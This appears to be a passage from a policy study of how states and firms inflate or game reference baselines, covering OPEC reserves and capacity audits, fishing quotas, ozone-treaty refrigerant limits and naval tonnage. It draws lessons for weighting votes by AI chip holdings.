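Oil exporters are a clearer case of countries changing a measured quantity for advantage, although much of the change may have been only in the reported figures. In the 1980s, five members of the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) raised their official oil reserves by a combined 237 billion barrels while the group was arguing over how to divide production. OPEC and its allies have since turned to measuring production capacity, which a country can raise by drilling wells as well as by claiming more capacity. Both quantities affect how much oil a member may produce, though neither carries votes.

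### What a quota is worth

OPEC tries to support the price of oil by limiting how much its members produce. It sets a ceiling for the group and divides it into a quota for each member. A member with a larger quota can sell more oil while the other members' limits help keep the price up. At $70 a barrel, an extra 100,000 barrels a day would bring in about $2.6 billion a year. If the ceiling stays the same, the other members have to produce that much less.

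OPEC first set quotas in March 1982. Members kept exceeding them, which helped push the price below $10 a barrel in the summer of 1986, according to *OPEC's challenge* (2003), by petroleum engineer Rafael Sandrea in Oil & Gas Journal. That year OPEC studied eight criteria for a lasting quota formula, including reserves, production capacity, past production, population and foreign debt, but its members could not agree on one.

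They objected that quotas based on past production would encourage countries to pump more whenever demand was high, and that quotas based on capacity would favor countries rich enough to keep wells idle. Many members treated the size of their reserves as a state secret, so other members would have had to trust their figures.

Sandrea proposed that, apart from a bonus for new discoveries, each member's quota should be the group's production ceiling multiplied by the member's share of total capacity. Compute-weighted voting uses the same arithmetic to allocate votes. In late 2002, OPEC had a capacity of about 29 million barrels a day and produced 24.8 million. If that production were the ceiling, a member able to produce 3 million barrels a day would get a quota of 2.57 million. If it added another million of capacity, its quota would rise to 3.31 million, and the other members' quotas would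 fall by a total of 740,000.

A member that merely claimed the extra million would get the same quota but could still produce only 3 million, so it would gain 430,000 barrels a day instead of 740,000. A state that overstated its chips, however, could cast all the extra votes it received, even though the chips did not exist.

### The revisions of the 1980s

Proven reserves are the oil that a country is reasonably certain to recover from known fields at current prices and with current technology. In *Market gives OPEC opportunity to improve oil reserves data* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2005), Ali Hussain, a former OPEC researcher, listed the largest revisions to reserve figures. *Estimated Oil Reserves, Selected OPEC Countries, 1980-1991*, which uses US government data, gives later dates for three of these revisions.

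| Country | Hussain's year and increase (billion barrels) | US data, year and increase (billion barrels) |
|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 1984: 26 | 1985: 26 |
| United Arab Emirates (UAE) | 1986: 64 | Not stated |
| Iran | 1986: 34 | Not stated |
| Iraq | 1987: 28 | 1988: 53 |
| Saudi Arabia | 1988: 85 | 1990: 88 |

The one-year differences for Kuwait and Iraq would make sense if one series recorded reserves at the end of each year and the other at the start of the next. That cannot explain the two-year difference for Saudi Arabia, where one set of compilers may have taken longer to adopt the new figure. Both sources have Iraq's reserves rising to 100 billion barrels, but the American data show a rise from 47 billion, while Hussain's figures imply a rise from 72 billion. The larger jump may combine several revisions that his source recorded separately.

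Whatever their exact dates, the revisions largely canceled each other out. Subtracting each country's increase from the level at which Hussain shows its reserves settling gives a rough estimate of its earlier reserves. On that basis, the UAE's share of the five countries' reserves rose from 8% to 15%, Iran's stayed at 14%, and the other three countries each lost 2 to 3 percentage points. But if Saudi Arabia had kept its old figure while the others raised theirs, its share would have dropped from 43% to 31%. A country that expected reserves to count toward quotas therefore had a reason to raise its figure even if it only wanted to keep its share.

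### Why members raised their figures

Hussain mentions the pursuit of larger quotas as one explanation and writes that reserves partly determined quotas at the time. He worked in OPEC's economics department from 1981 to 1986, so he was well placed to know. Sandrea is more definite and writes that many countries raised their "book" reserves to position themselves for a quota system. Neither quotes an official or a document that gives quotas as the reason.

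The upward revisions may also have been partly honest corrections. Foreign companies ran most of the Gulf's oil fields until governments took control of them, largely in the 1970s. The companies might have kept their estimates low out of caution, or to keep host governments from demanding more production or higher payments. This explanation is weaker for the UAE, which made the largest revision in proportion to its reserves, because foreign companies kept stakes in Abu Dhabi's main fields. It also does not explain why the revisions came so close together, years after most of the takeovers.

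Engineers can also raise an estimate without a new discovery, for example when they learn that they can recover more oil from an old field. But the UAE's reserves almost tripled. If the earlier estimate assumed that 30% of the oil was recoverable, better recovery alone would have to raise that share to nearly 90%, far more than most fields yield. Prices were falling, which makes less oil worth recovering, so they don't help explain the increases either. According to the source of the American data, there were no significant new discoveries.

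The figures reported after the revisions are also evidence against careful technical work. Hussain shows that the UAE reported reserves of exactly 98.1 billion barrels every year from 1987 to 1995, while pumping 6.7 billion. Iran reported 92.9 billion for eight years while pumping 8.3 billion. For these figures to be accurate, each country would have had to find exactly as much oil as it pumped. The unchanging figures suggest that governments chose them for political reasons, though these could have included prestige or rivalry. Iraq adopted its round figure of 100 billion a year after Iran moved to 92.9 billion, while the two countries were at war.

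The more serious objection to the quota explanation is that OPEC never adopted a formula based on reserves. When members agreed on new quotas in 1993, they compromised by using past production, adjusted toward current capacity. Qatar, Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Iran gained, and the rest lost. The UAE lost despite nearly tripling its reserves, while Qatar gained without a large revision in either list.

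Larger reserve figures did not reliably bring larger quotas, but members could not have known that in the mid-1980s. Reserves were on the list of criteria in 1986, and raising the official figure had almost no downside, so even a small chance of helping in negotiations could have justified a revision. A state that expected talks on a halt to AI training might likewise exaggerate its compute before anyone had proposed a voting formula.

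A later episode fits the quota explanation better. In October 2010, Iraq had no quota, but its production was about to grow quickly and other members were likely to want it back under one. According to *OPEC's reserves reflect politics* (Tippee, 2010), Iraq raised its reported reserves from 115 billion to 143 billion barrels that month, and within days Iran raised its own from 138 billion to 150 billion. Tippee, the editor of the Oil & Gas Journal, writes that OPEC often considers reserves when it sets quotas, which encourages members to inflate their reserve figures.

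He also calculates that even if 30% of the reserves reported before the 2010 increases did not exist, Kuwait would have had enough oil for 117 years at recent production rates, Iraq for 95 and Iran for 69. Inflated figures do little harm to the countries that publish them, because no shortage would have exposed the exaggeration for generations. Quotas were therefore probably one reason for the revisions, along with some genuine correction and a good deal of rivalry, but it is impossible to say how many of the 237 billion barrels each accounts for.

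### An outside audit of capacity

OPEC now sets production targets with Russia and other allies, as OPEC+. For 2027 the group wanted targets based on each member's maximum sustainable production capacity, as measured by outsiders. Hürriyet Daily News' *OPEC+ facing tricky talks on 2027 output, capacity targets* (2026) reports that the American consulting firm DeGolyer and MacNaughton spent two years on the analysis. In mid-November 2026, OPEC's secretary-general, Haitham Al Ghais, described the process as "independent and objective." According to EconoTimes' *Seven OPEC+ Producers End Meeting Without Disclosing 2027 Oil Targets* (2026), OPEC said the results would be the reference for the 2027 baselines, the quantities from which it calculates each member's target.

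Iraq, OPEC's second-largest producer, rejected the firm's estimate of its capacity. Reuters reported the estimate as 4.9 million barrels a day, while Hürriyet Daily News, citing Bloomberg, gave 5 million. The second figure is almost certainly the first rounded up, because ПРАЙМ's *Ирак отверг оценку ОПЕК+ добычи нефти менее 5 млн баррелей в сутки* (2026), a Russian report of the same Bloomberg story, puts the estimate at less than 5 million.

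Iraq estimated its capacity at 5.2 million barrels a day, only about 6% above the firm's estimate. But it asked for a quota of 5.9 million, according to *Iraq seen to consider suspending Opec membership amid capacity clash* (2026), a Reuters story in Gulf Times. That is 700,000 more than Iraq said it could produce, so the audit could not have settled the dispute even if the firm had accepted Iraq's estimate in full. In The Express Tribune's *Iraq seeks higher OPEC oil production quota* (2026), the country's oil minister argues from need rather than measured capacity, saying that Iraq has to develop its infrastructure and deserves "special consideration."

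Iraq's statistics may also have weakened its case. Scott (2026), in *900,000 Bpd Data Gap Undermines Iraq's Push*, reported a gap of 900,000 barrels a day between the production Iraq declares and what independent analysts measure. That is three times the difference between Iraq's estimate of its capacity and the auditor's.

On November 29, OPEC+ put off its decision on the new baselines. Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler (2026), in *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge*, reported that Iraq had held up the assessment and that members would keep their existing targets for the first quarter of 2027. Members that wanted more talks with the consultants have until the end of March. According to Al-Monitor's *OPEC+ puts off contentious production capacity decision* (2026), the decision is due on June 6, 2027, or earlier if market conditions allow.

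It is less certain that Kazakhstan objected. Reuters's sources said that it also considered its estimate too low, but its energy ministry denied being dissatisfied, according to the Kazakh news report *Казахстан опроверг сообщения Reuters о разногласиях с ОПЕК+* (Ак Жайык). Kazakhstan might have raised the matter privately to avoid a public quarrel.

Iraq made a similar denial on November 30, after three people told Reuters that it was considering suspending its OPEC membership or leaving. The oil ministry called its position on the assessment "purely technical" (Ya Libnan, *Iraq denies intention to suspend OPEC membership, Reuters*, 2026). Lee's *Iraq Reaffirms OPEC Commitment* (2026) reported the same denial on December 2. The ministry's phrase probably understates the dispute, because Iraq's request far exceeded its own estimate of its capacity.

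Two wars made capacity harder to measure. Iran had largely closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the Gulf's oil leaves, and Ukraine and Russia were attacking each other's energy infrastructure. Russia produced 8.4 million barrels a day in October, against a quota of almost 10 million. Jorge Leon, an analyst at the research firm Rystad Energy, said that every country producing less than usual could plausibly call the shortfall temporary. An auditor then can't rely on engineering alone to decide whether capacity means what a country can produce now or what it could produce after repairs.

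### The UAE's investment and exit

The UAE tried for years to raise its quota by pointing to capacity it had built. In November 2018 ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company, announced plans to raise its capacity to 5 million barrels a day by 2030. Four years later it moved the target up to 2027, under a $150 billion investment plan that also covered gas and other businesses.

OPEC+ did not automatically credit the UAE for its new capacity, because it calculated production cuts from a baseline of 3.17 million barrels a day, the country's output in October 2018. In July 2021 the UAE blocked an agreement and asked for a baseline of 3.8 million. The compromise set the baseline at 3.5 million from May 2022, which gave the UAE slightly more than half the increase it wanted.

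That settlement did not last. The UAE left OPEC and OPEC+ on May 1, 2026, according to The Times Of Central Asia's *OPEC*. Hürriyet Daily News says the UAE left because it was angry at quotas set under Saudi leadership and wanted to increase production sharply. Angola had already left in 2024 after a dispute over its quota.

The UAE probably invested in capacity mainly to sell more oil, and it needed a larger quota to do so while it remained a member of OPEC. If it had built the capacity chiefly to win a larger quota, it would have had little reason to leave the group that set the quotas. Quotas may still have affected the investment at the margin. The 2021 compromise showed that a member with unused capacity could win a higher baseline, and ADNOC brought its capacity target forward the following year.

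Like oil capacity, chips could be used commercially whether or not they brought votes. The UAE's exit also shows how capacity can weaken an agreement. The more oil the UAE could produce beyond its quota, the more it stood to gain by leaving. A state that bought chips to gain influence in a vote on AI training, and then lost that vote, would likewise have more to gain from withdrawing than before it bought them.

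### Reporting more or acquiring more

A country can raise its measured holdings by acquiring more or by reporting more. The UAE built new capacity, while the reserve revisions of the 1980s look mostly like changes in reporting. Either method would also gain a country votes under compute-weighted voting. In the example with 20 million chips, state B would have to spend at least $11 billion on a million new chips to gain 4 percentage points of the votes. If nobody checked, it could gain the same share at almost no cost by falsely declaring a million chips.

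An independent audit would stop governments from exaggerating their chip holdings, provided inspectors could find and count the chips. It would not stop them from buying chips to gain votes, because those chips would pass the audit. An audit might even increase purchases, since governments could no longer gain votes by exaggerating. That could be worse for a halt to AI training than false claims, because the purchased chips could be used to train models.

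Sandrea's proposal for oil shows how an audit can influence what members acquire. He suggested counting the production that a country could reach within 30 days and sustain for at least 90, and having each member prove it by producing at its maximum for 30 days a year. A country could not pass that test by claiming oil it didn't have, but it could pass by building wells it normally kept shut. A test of working chips would have the same weakness, because a country could pass it by buying chips it normally left idle.

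The OPEC+ dispute also suggests that negotiators would argue with the auditor's definitions once they could no longer submit their own totals. Iraq's and the consultants' figures differed by about 6%. Measuring computing power in 16-bit rather than 8-bit arithmetic could halve the total for some chips, even if every government agreed on the number and location of the chips. Governments would also disagree about whether to count chips in storage or in data centers without enough power, much as oil producers disagree about wells that a war has put out of use.

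OPEC+ could keep its old targets while members argued. A voting body could also keep its old weights during a dispute, but the world's stock of AI chips is growing by a factor of 2.6 a year. After a six-month delay, the weights would be based on a total nearly 40% too small. States that had added chips more slowly than the rest would benefit from the old weights, so they would have a reason to keep disputing the new count.

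## Reference years for fishing quotas and refrigerant limits

OPEC+ members argued over how much their wells could currently produce. Fisheries regulators and the countries in the ozone treaty also had to decide which years to measure. Fishers can't increase their catch in a year that has already passed, but if the reference years are in the future, anyone who knows the rule can prepare for them.

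Most programs of this kind give out rights in proportion to past use, which is called grandfathering. Costello and Grainger (2022), in *Grandfathering with Anticipation*, model a firm that expects this. In their model, each extra ton of fish or pollution brings the firm a larger future right as well as today's profit, so it takes or emits more than it would if it expected no regulation. They also simulated a quota market for 4,898 firms that fish the high seas. Fish stocks fell further in the simulation when firms expected grandfathering than when nobody planned a market. No such market exists, so the result is an estimate of how strong the incentive could be and not evidence of what fishers have done.

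### Catch history and the surf clam fleet

An individual fishing quota gives its holder a share of the total catch that regulators allow each year. Under a simple catch-history formula, an owner whose boat landed 2% of the fleet's catch during the qualifying years gets 2% of the quota and can usually sell or lease it. It can therefore make sense for owners to fish at a loss in those years to get a larger quota.

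In *A Tale of Two Clams* (2005), the economist Sylvia Brandt looked for this behavior in two American fisheries that switched to tradable quotas in 1990. Surf clam owners had known since the mid-1980s that their quotas would depend on each vessel's past catch. Until shortly before the change, almost everyone thought that ocean quahogs, another clam, would stay outside the system, so Brandt used the quahog fishery for comparison.

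A moratorium kept new vessels out of the surf clam fishery, but owners could return idle licensed vessels to service. The median number of active vessels rose from 119 in 1980–1984 to 138 in 1985–1989, with a peak of 144 in 1986. Once the owners had their quotas, the median fell to 56. Surf clam productivity fell by 5.5% during the negotiations, compared with 1.2% for quahogs.

The productivity figures are fairly weak evidence, because surf clam productivity varied by much more than 5.5% from year to year in the early 1980s. The vessel counts are more convincing, but they have another possible explanation. Regulators cut the time each vessel could spend harvesting surf clams by 88% between 1983 and 1986, so an owner could have brought back an idle boat just to get more hours at sea, and would not have needed it once quotas replaced the limits on hours. Brandt attributes the return of the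 vessels to the race for quota, which probably played a part, but the quahog comparison cannot separate its effect from that of the limits on hours.

The Canadian fisheries official David Bevan told a parliamentary committee, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that he could not recall fishers investing ahead of a quota system to get a larger share. He thought it would be too risky because they might end up with less than they had hoped. His recollection is only anecdotal evidence, but American regulators deliberately try to create the risk he described.

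### Control dates

When an American fishery council starts to consider limiting access to a fishery, it often announces a control date. The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Summary of Control Dates for Limiting Entry in Pacific Council Managed Fisheries* (2024) explains that the council may later recommend not counting anything fishers do after that date toward qualifying for access. The government publishes the date in the Federal Register, its official journal. The National Marine Fisheries Service (2013) announced a control date of March 1, 2013, for trawlers in the western Gulf of Alaska, to discourage speculative entry while the regional council considered a quota program.

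The councils had seen people rush into fisheries when there was no such warning. The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Control date*, a notice about tuna and other migratory species, says this often happens when people hear that a new management plan is coming.

However, a control date is only a warning. A National Marine Fisheries Service notice for Hawaii's charter fishery states that the date does not commit regulators to any particular rules. Another notice, for Jonah crab, reproduced by JURIST, says that regulators may choose a different date or never use one. Fishers therefore still have some incentive to fish after the date. If counting a ton of fish caught after the date would bring quota worth $1,000, and a fisher sees a 20% chance that regulators will move the date late enough to count it, catching that ton still brings an expected $200 of quota.

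### Pacific whiting, 2003 to 2016

Trawlers catch Pacific whiting off Washington, Oregon and California. The Pacific council had wanted a quota program for trawlers since at least 2000, but Congress had banned new ones. Soon after the ban ended, the council chose a control date of November 6, 2003. The program started more than seven years later, on January 1, 2011. It gave boats quota based on their permits' catch from 1994 to 2003, and onshore processors quota based on the fish they had handled from 1998 to 2004.

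Several companies that had expanded after those years sued, because the law required regulators to consider current as well as past harvests. In December 2011 a federal judge ruled that regulators had not properly explained why they used recent data for some purposes but not others. The regulators then studied how later cutoffs would affect the shore-based boats' quota. The US District Court for the Northern District of California reported the results in *Pacific Dawn, LLC v. Pritzker* (2013).

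| Qualifying years | Quota that would change hands | Permits gaining | Permits losing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994–2007 | 6.3% | 27 | 38 |
| 1994–2010 | 9.0% | 25 | 40 |
| 2000–2010 | 17.4% | 28 | 37 |

Adding seven recent years to the original ten reference years would have reallocated 9% of the quota. Dropping the 1990s as well would have reallocated almost twice as much. A long reference period greatly dilutes recent growth, whatever caused it.

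The Pacific Fishery Management Council voted unanimously in September 2012 to keep the original years. Its *Reconsideration of Initial Catch Share Allocations* (2012) argues that a later cutoff would reward people who had expanded despite the warning, at the expense of those who had heeded it. The same judge accepted the new explanation in 2013, and the Ninth Circuit upheld that ruling in *Pacific Dawn LLC v. Pritzker* (2016), more than twelve years after the control date.

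It is hard to tell how much fishing the control date prevented. Fishers testified that without a credible date they would have leased out their Alaskan quotas and caught more whiting on the West Coast. They may have been right, but witnesses who benefited from the date had a motive to say so. The council acknowledges that the fleet still had too many boats after 2003 and that some companies kept adding processing plants. Prices and the allowable catch rose in those years, so companies had reason to expand even if they expected no quota for it.

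The old cutoff also gave quota to people who had stopped fishing. Twenty shore-based permits with no whiting landings after 2003 received about 10% of the shore-based quota. Regulators replied that most of the owners were still active with other permits or in other fisheries. By their count, only nine permits belonged to owners with no fishing history off the West Coast or Alaska after 2003, and these had 1.3% of the shore-based quota. Owners could sell or lease their quota to working boats, and in 2011 the fleet caught 98.3% of its whiting limit. But the recipients still kept the windfall, because newcomers had to pay them for quota.

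### When regulators move the date

The council did extend one cutoff date, counting processors' work through 2004, because its early notices were unclear. The first, in January 2004, named vessel owners and crew as people who might qualify for quota but did not clearly mention processors. A second notice came out after the 2004 whiting season had started, and a third, in May 2005, cleared up the remaining confusion. The council had also replaced an earlier control date of July 11, 1987, with August 1, 1988, because nobody had published the first one.

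Companies that wanted a later cutoff for whiting pointed to six fisheries elsewhere in the country where regulators had changed control dates. In the Atlantic mackerel fishery, regulators set a date in 1992 and withdrew it two years later because they saw no need to limit entry. When they returned to the idea, they chose September 12, 1997, did little with that date for almost five years, and then switched to July 5, 2002. A fisher who stayed out in 1998 because of the 1997 date would have been worse off than one who ignored it, since catches from 1998 could count under the new date.

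The Pacific Fishery Management Council found that work on the rules had stopped or stalled in all six fisheries before the dates changed. By contrast, its own program came up at 52 meetings between 2003 and 2008. The council made this comparison while defending its decision, and relied partly on personal communications with officials elsewhere. The distinction is still useful, because fishers can reasonably conclude that regulators have abandoned a date if nobody has worked on the program for years, but have less reason to think so if meetings continue every month.

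The council also worried that participants would delay negotiations if they expected the date to move. Fishers who were expanding could hold out for a later date that rewarded them, and opponents could stall in the hope that a dispute over the date would defeat the program. OPEC+ members that benefited from old baselines had a similar interest in delay. A firm cutoff removes the expanding fishers' motive, because catch landed after that date no longer adds to anyone's record.

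### The 1986 baseline for CFCs

The Montreal Protocol, signed on September 16, 1987, limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It first covered CFCs, once the standard refrigerants, and halons, used in fire extinguishers. Many users of CFCs later switched to HCFCs, which damage ozone less, and then to HFCs, which don't damage it but are powerful greenhouse gases.

Negotiators of the treaty on CFCs chose a reference year that was already over. The treaty, as published by the British government (FCDO, 1990), required industrialized countries to cut production and consumption to half of their 1986 levels by the year starting in July 1998. They could exceed the production limit by up to 15% of the 1986 level, partly to supply developing countries.

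A strict 1986 baseline would have ignored factories already under construction. *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* let an industrialized country add a new factory's output to its 1986 production if the factory was under construction or contracted for before September 16, 1987. National legislation also had to provide for the factory before January 1, 1987, and the country had to finish it by the end of 1990. The extra production could not raise the country's annual consumption above 0.5 kilograms per person.

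These conditions left little room for a late rush. A government that signed a construction contract in the final days of the talks would have met the September deadline but missed the January one, unless it had provided for the factory the year before. The exception suited planned economies such as the Soviet Union, where official plans listed factories years ahead. It was much less useful to a private company whose planned expansion was not mentioned in national law.

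Even when the reference year is in the past, people may have acted differently that year because they expected limits. Countries had agreed in 1985 to a general convention on protecting the ozone layer, so a producer in 1986 could have guessed that limits would follow. Costello and Grainger cite a 2005 study by Auffhammer and colleagues, which found that CFC releases rose in anticipation of the Montreal Protocol. But companies might also have produced more because they expected to lose the right to do so later, just as Chinese chip buyers feared losing access to imports. The same review cites a case where fishing in an area more than doubled after the announcement of a future marine reserve. The fishers were probably trying to catch fish while they could, since a reserve does not reward past catch.

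### Later baselines for developing countries

The treaty's members later extended the limits to other chemicals and gave developing countries more time. The Kigali Amendment of October 2016 added HFCs.

| Chemicals and countries | Reference years | Agreed | Limits begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs, industrialized countries | 1986 | 1987 | 1989 |
| HCFCs, developing countries | 2009–2010 | 2007 | 2013 |
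| HFCs, most industrialized countries | 2011–2013 | 2016 | 2019 |
| HFCs, China and most developing countries | 2020–2022 | 2016 | 2024 |
| HFCs, India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and the Gulf Arab states | 2024–2026 | 2016 | 2028 |

For industrialized countries, the Kigali Amendment used reference years that were already over, so an American producer could no longer change its output in them. Developing countries were given reference years that had not yet begun, which left a Chinese producer more than three years to prepare.

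A developing country's HFC baseline is its average use in the reference years plus 65% of its HCFC baseline, to allow for equipment that will switch from HCFCs to HFCs. Its limit therefore depends partly on the 2009–2010 HCFC figures, which were fixed long before 2016.

### China's race for HFC quota

*A transformation from the second generation to the third generation* (2020), an article in the trade magazine China Chemical Reporter, reported that some Chinese producers were speeding up construction of HFC plants to be ready for the reference years and compete for larger quotas. The government had not yet published the quota formula, but companies expected it to be based on their sales.

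In January 2023, just after the reference period ended, the Chinese financial newspaper Securities Times reported in *配额之争尘埃落定 氟化工产业格局有望重塑* that producers had sold at a loss for three years to win quota. R32, a common air-conditioner refrigerant, cost about 18,000 yuan a ton to make and sold for 12,000 to 14,000. In 2020 the producer Juhua sold 46% more HFCs to outside customers at prices 32% lower, which brought in roughly the same revenue. Its total profit fell from 899 million yuan to 95 million.

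A company could have recovered these losses later. If each ton of average annual sales over the three years brought a ton of annual quota, an extra ton of quota required an extra ton of sales in each year. At a loss of 4,000 to 6,000 yuan a ton, that would cost 12,000 to 18,000 yuan. If the extra quota later earned a profit of 3,000 yuan a year, the company would recover that cost in four to six years. CHEAA, the Chinese appliance industry's association, reports that HFC prices rose steadily in 2024 and 2025, once quotas limited supply.

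Ordinary growth explains some of the expansion. According to Refindustry's *Sustained Increases in Hydrofluorocarbon Emissions from China and Implications for Global Emissions*, a trade summary of a scientific study, China's HFC emissions had risen substantially over two decades. Manufacturers were also switching air conditioners from HCFCs to HFCs. But emissions are a poor test of a sudden rise in production, because much refrigerant leaks from equipment years after factories produce it.

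Weak demand and excess capacity could also explain the low prices. The pandemic reduced demand, and by September 2022 Chinese factories could make more than a million tons a year of the three main HFCs, about twice what they had produced in 2021. Companies with too much capacity often sell below their full costs, as long as the price covers materials and energy. Juhua could also have increased its sales by taking customers from rivals, without increasing China's total.

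Producers' behavior at the end of the period is harder to explain that way. Yonghe, another producer, stopped making R32 a month or two before the article appeared, because it thought it had sold enough to secure its quota. A representative of a third company, Sanmei, asked why anyone would keep selling at a loss in 2023, when sales no longer affected quotas. These statements are better evidence of motive than anything in the OPEC case, where no official gave quotas as the reason for raising reserve figures. They make it very likely that the reference years increased sales, but they don't show by how much.

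*China's emissions of climate-harming refrigerants*, a critique by the environmental group Environmental Investigation Agency, puts China's 2023 consumption at 769 million tons of carbon dioxide equivalent, or 85% of its final baseline. That implies a baseline of about 905 million tons, so China could increase its use by nearly 18% without exceeding the limit. Even after the 10% cut due in 2029, the limit will be about 6% above the 2023 level. Some of this room may come from the race for quota, but some comes from the HCFC allowance, which would have raised the limit even if every company had behaved normally.

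Regulators kept the total surf clam harvest roughly steady, so owners competed for shares of it. By contrast, when Chinese companies raised the national average, they could increase the total amount of refrigerant that the whole industry would later be allowed to make. Votes weighted by chips would combine both effects, with states competing for shares while the stock of chips grew.

### Years with less evidence

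HCFC production before 2010 is hard to interpret because companies had another reason to inflate it. Making HCFC-22 creates a byproduct, HFC-23, which is a very powerful greenhouse gas. The United Nations' Clean Development Mechanism gave factories carbon credits for destroying it. According to Inside Climate News (2021), the credits were so valuable that producers, most of them in China, made extra HCFC-22 to have more HFC-23 to destroy. The European Union, the largest buyer of the credits, stopped paying for them in 2013.

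The 2009–2010 reference years fell within this period, so a jump in HCFC-22 production could reflect either motive or rising demand for air conditioners. Other HCFCs would provide a clearer test. For example, making HCFC-141b, a chemical used in insulating foam, produces no HFC-23 and so earned none of these credits. If its production also rose unusually fast in 2009 and 2010, then leveled off before limits began in 2013, the baseline would be a more likely cause.

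It is too early to tell whether companies increased production to raise the baseline in India, Pakistan and the other countries whose HFC reference years end this month. Governments have nine months after the end of each year to report their figures, so those for 2026 are not due until September 2027. A surge would be especially hard to identify in India, where sales of air conditioners are growing quickly anyway. The 2027 figures may be the most informative, because sales that year will no longer raise the baseline and the limit will not yet apply. If production falls sharply while sales of air conditioners keep growing, companies were probably producing extra to raise the baseline, although the fall could also come from companies using up stocks.

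### Past years, averages and late developers

Using a past reference year weakens the incentive to inflate a record, but it works less well once people learn to expect it. In *Allocation and Uncertainty*, law professor Nash (2009) explains that basing rights on past behavior works because people did not know at the time what would count. After a few such programs, they begin to guess, so Nash recommends that governments vary the criteria unpredictably.

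Regulators can keep the reference date unpredictable until they announce it and then refuse to move it, which is consistent with the Pacific council's insistence on keeping its word. The whiting control date came soon after Congress lifted its ban on new quota programs, so alert fishers had some warning but little time to build a catch record before it.

Costello and Grainger doubt that past dates will keep working. They think users of almost any unregulated resource now suspect a market may come, and that in many cases nobody has measured past use. Governments also sometimes ignore the advice to use a past date. The European Union announced its carbon market in 2001 and based the first permits on emissions from 2001 to 2004, which may have encouraged companies to pollute more during those years. The economists propose reversing the formula, so that a firm gets more rights if it emits less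 before the market starts. This would remove the race to increase use, but heavy users might resist a rule that gave them less than they expected.

As at Intelsat and the IMF, averaging helps mainly against late surges, and longer periods help more. If a boat owner doubles the catch in the last year, a three-year average rises by a third but a ten-year average by only 10%. But when the whole period lies in the future, a company can inflate every year, as Chinese producers apparently did. Averaging then makes the race longer and more expensive without stopping it. A company that expects the resulting rights to last for decades may well accept three bad years to get them.

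The main objection to past dates is that they favor whoever developed first. The Alaskan halibut and sablefish program, approved in 1993, gave quota only to owners and lessees of boats that had landed those fish between 1988 and 1990. Someone who fished only from 1991 to 1993 got nothing, even though someone who last fished in 1988 could qualify. An appeals court accepted this in 1996, though it said the gap "pushed the limits of reasonableness." It reasoned that a later cutoff would have encouraged "the speculative over-investment and overfishing which the regulatory scheme was meant to restrain." Nash quotes a New England deckhand who had worked on a fishing boat for 11 years, hoped to buy his own, and said, "I don't want the door shut on me."

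In 1986 most people in developing countries had no refrigerator, so a baseline from that year would have held those countries to a small fraction of the refrigerant that richer ones used per person. Any state with few AI chips on the reference date would object for the same reason. Kigali's future baselines gave poorer countries room to grow, but they also gave producers a reason to use up that room early. The countries and companies that could expand fastest benefited most, and a poor country with no chemical industry gained little.

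The original Montreal Protocol handled this problem better. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs and halons per person could delay their cuts by ten years. An amendment later set their baseline at average consumption in 1995–1997 or 0.3 kilograms per person, whichever was lower. A country that used 0.1 kilograms per person could still triple its baseline by consuming more, but consumption above 0.3 kilograms would not raise it further.

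## Warship tonnage in the Washington Naval Treaty

Warships, like chips, are an expensive stock that lasts for many years, whereas fishing and refrigerant baselines measure what people catch or sell in a year. In November 1921 the main naval powers met in Washington to limit their warships while some of their shipyards were still building more. The treaty they signed in February 1922 fixed the American, British and Japanese battle fleets at a ratio of 5:5:3.

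The ratio covered capital ships, meaning battleships and the faster but more thinly armored battle cruisers. Negotiators measured each fleet by its tonnage, the combined weight of its ships.

### Why the three navies were building

In 1916 the US Congress approved a program that included ten battleships and six battle cruisers. Britain was then restricting American trade with Germany, and *The Naval Battle of Paris* (Jones, 2009) quotes President Woodrow Wilson telling an adviser, "Let us build a bigger navy than hers and do what we please!" In 1917 the United States postponed the battleships to build escorts against German submarines. It later resumed work on the battleships.

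Japan planned an "eight-eight" fleet of eight modern battleships and eight battle cruisers. In a chapter of Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994), the historian Sadao Asada explains that Japanese intelligence had obtained American war plans. Japan's naval staff concluded from these plans that the US needed a three-to-two advantage to win in the western Pacific, so they wanted at least 70% of American strength, just enough to deny the US fleet that advantage.

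At the end of the First World War, Britain canceled three sister ships of the battle cruiser Hood, hoping that the United States would slow its shipbuilding too. When that failed, the British government reluctantly decided in the winter of 1920–21 to compete, and authorized four even larger ships.

All three governments mainly wanted security and standing, but Wilson also used planned ships to bargain. In late 1918, shortly before the Paris peace conference, he asked Congress for a second building program at least as large as the first. As Jones recounts, Wilson called it "essential to our purpose here" and was willing to postpone the contracts if the conference agreed to reduce armaments. His adviser Edward House saw the program mainly as a way to bargain, while Admiral William Benson, the navy's senior officer, wanted the ships. The British Admiralty thought any American program aimed at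 supremacy was a bluff.

Wilson wanted to trade the ships away rather than have them counted, so his tactic was closer to MacAskill's idea of buying chips as leverage than to buying them for votes. In one clear case, Japan hurried work on its battleship Mutsu because of the Washington talks, as the historian John Maurer describes in his chapter of Goldstein and Maurer.

### Counting unfinished ships

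The US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the conference on November 12, 1921 with a detailed plan, printed in Harding and Hughes's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921). The United States, Britain and Japan would stop building capital ships for at least ten years, abandon the ones they had started, and scrap many of their older ones. The United States would give up 15 unfinished ships, on which it had spent more than $330 million. Britain would give up the four ships it had authorized, and Japan seven new ships, two of which it had not yet begun. The Spectator (1921) reported that this would leave 22 British capital ships, 18 American and 10 Japanese.

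Few people had expected such deep cuts. The US Navy's General Board, a group of senior advisers, had wanted the powers to finish most of the ships they had started. According to *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*, the board's plan would have let the American and British fleets grow to a million tons each and Japan's to 600,000. The ratio was the same as in Hughes's plan, but the fleets would have been about twice as large, so agreeing on each country's share did not by itself limit the total.

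Hughes based the ratio on existing strength, including credit for work already done on unfinished ships. A 40,000-ton battleship that was 60% complete would count as 24,000 tons. In the U.S. State Department telegram *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, he wrote that the result was "nearer 10–5 than 10–6" and that he had offered Japan 10–6 to be generous.

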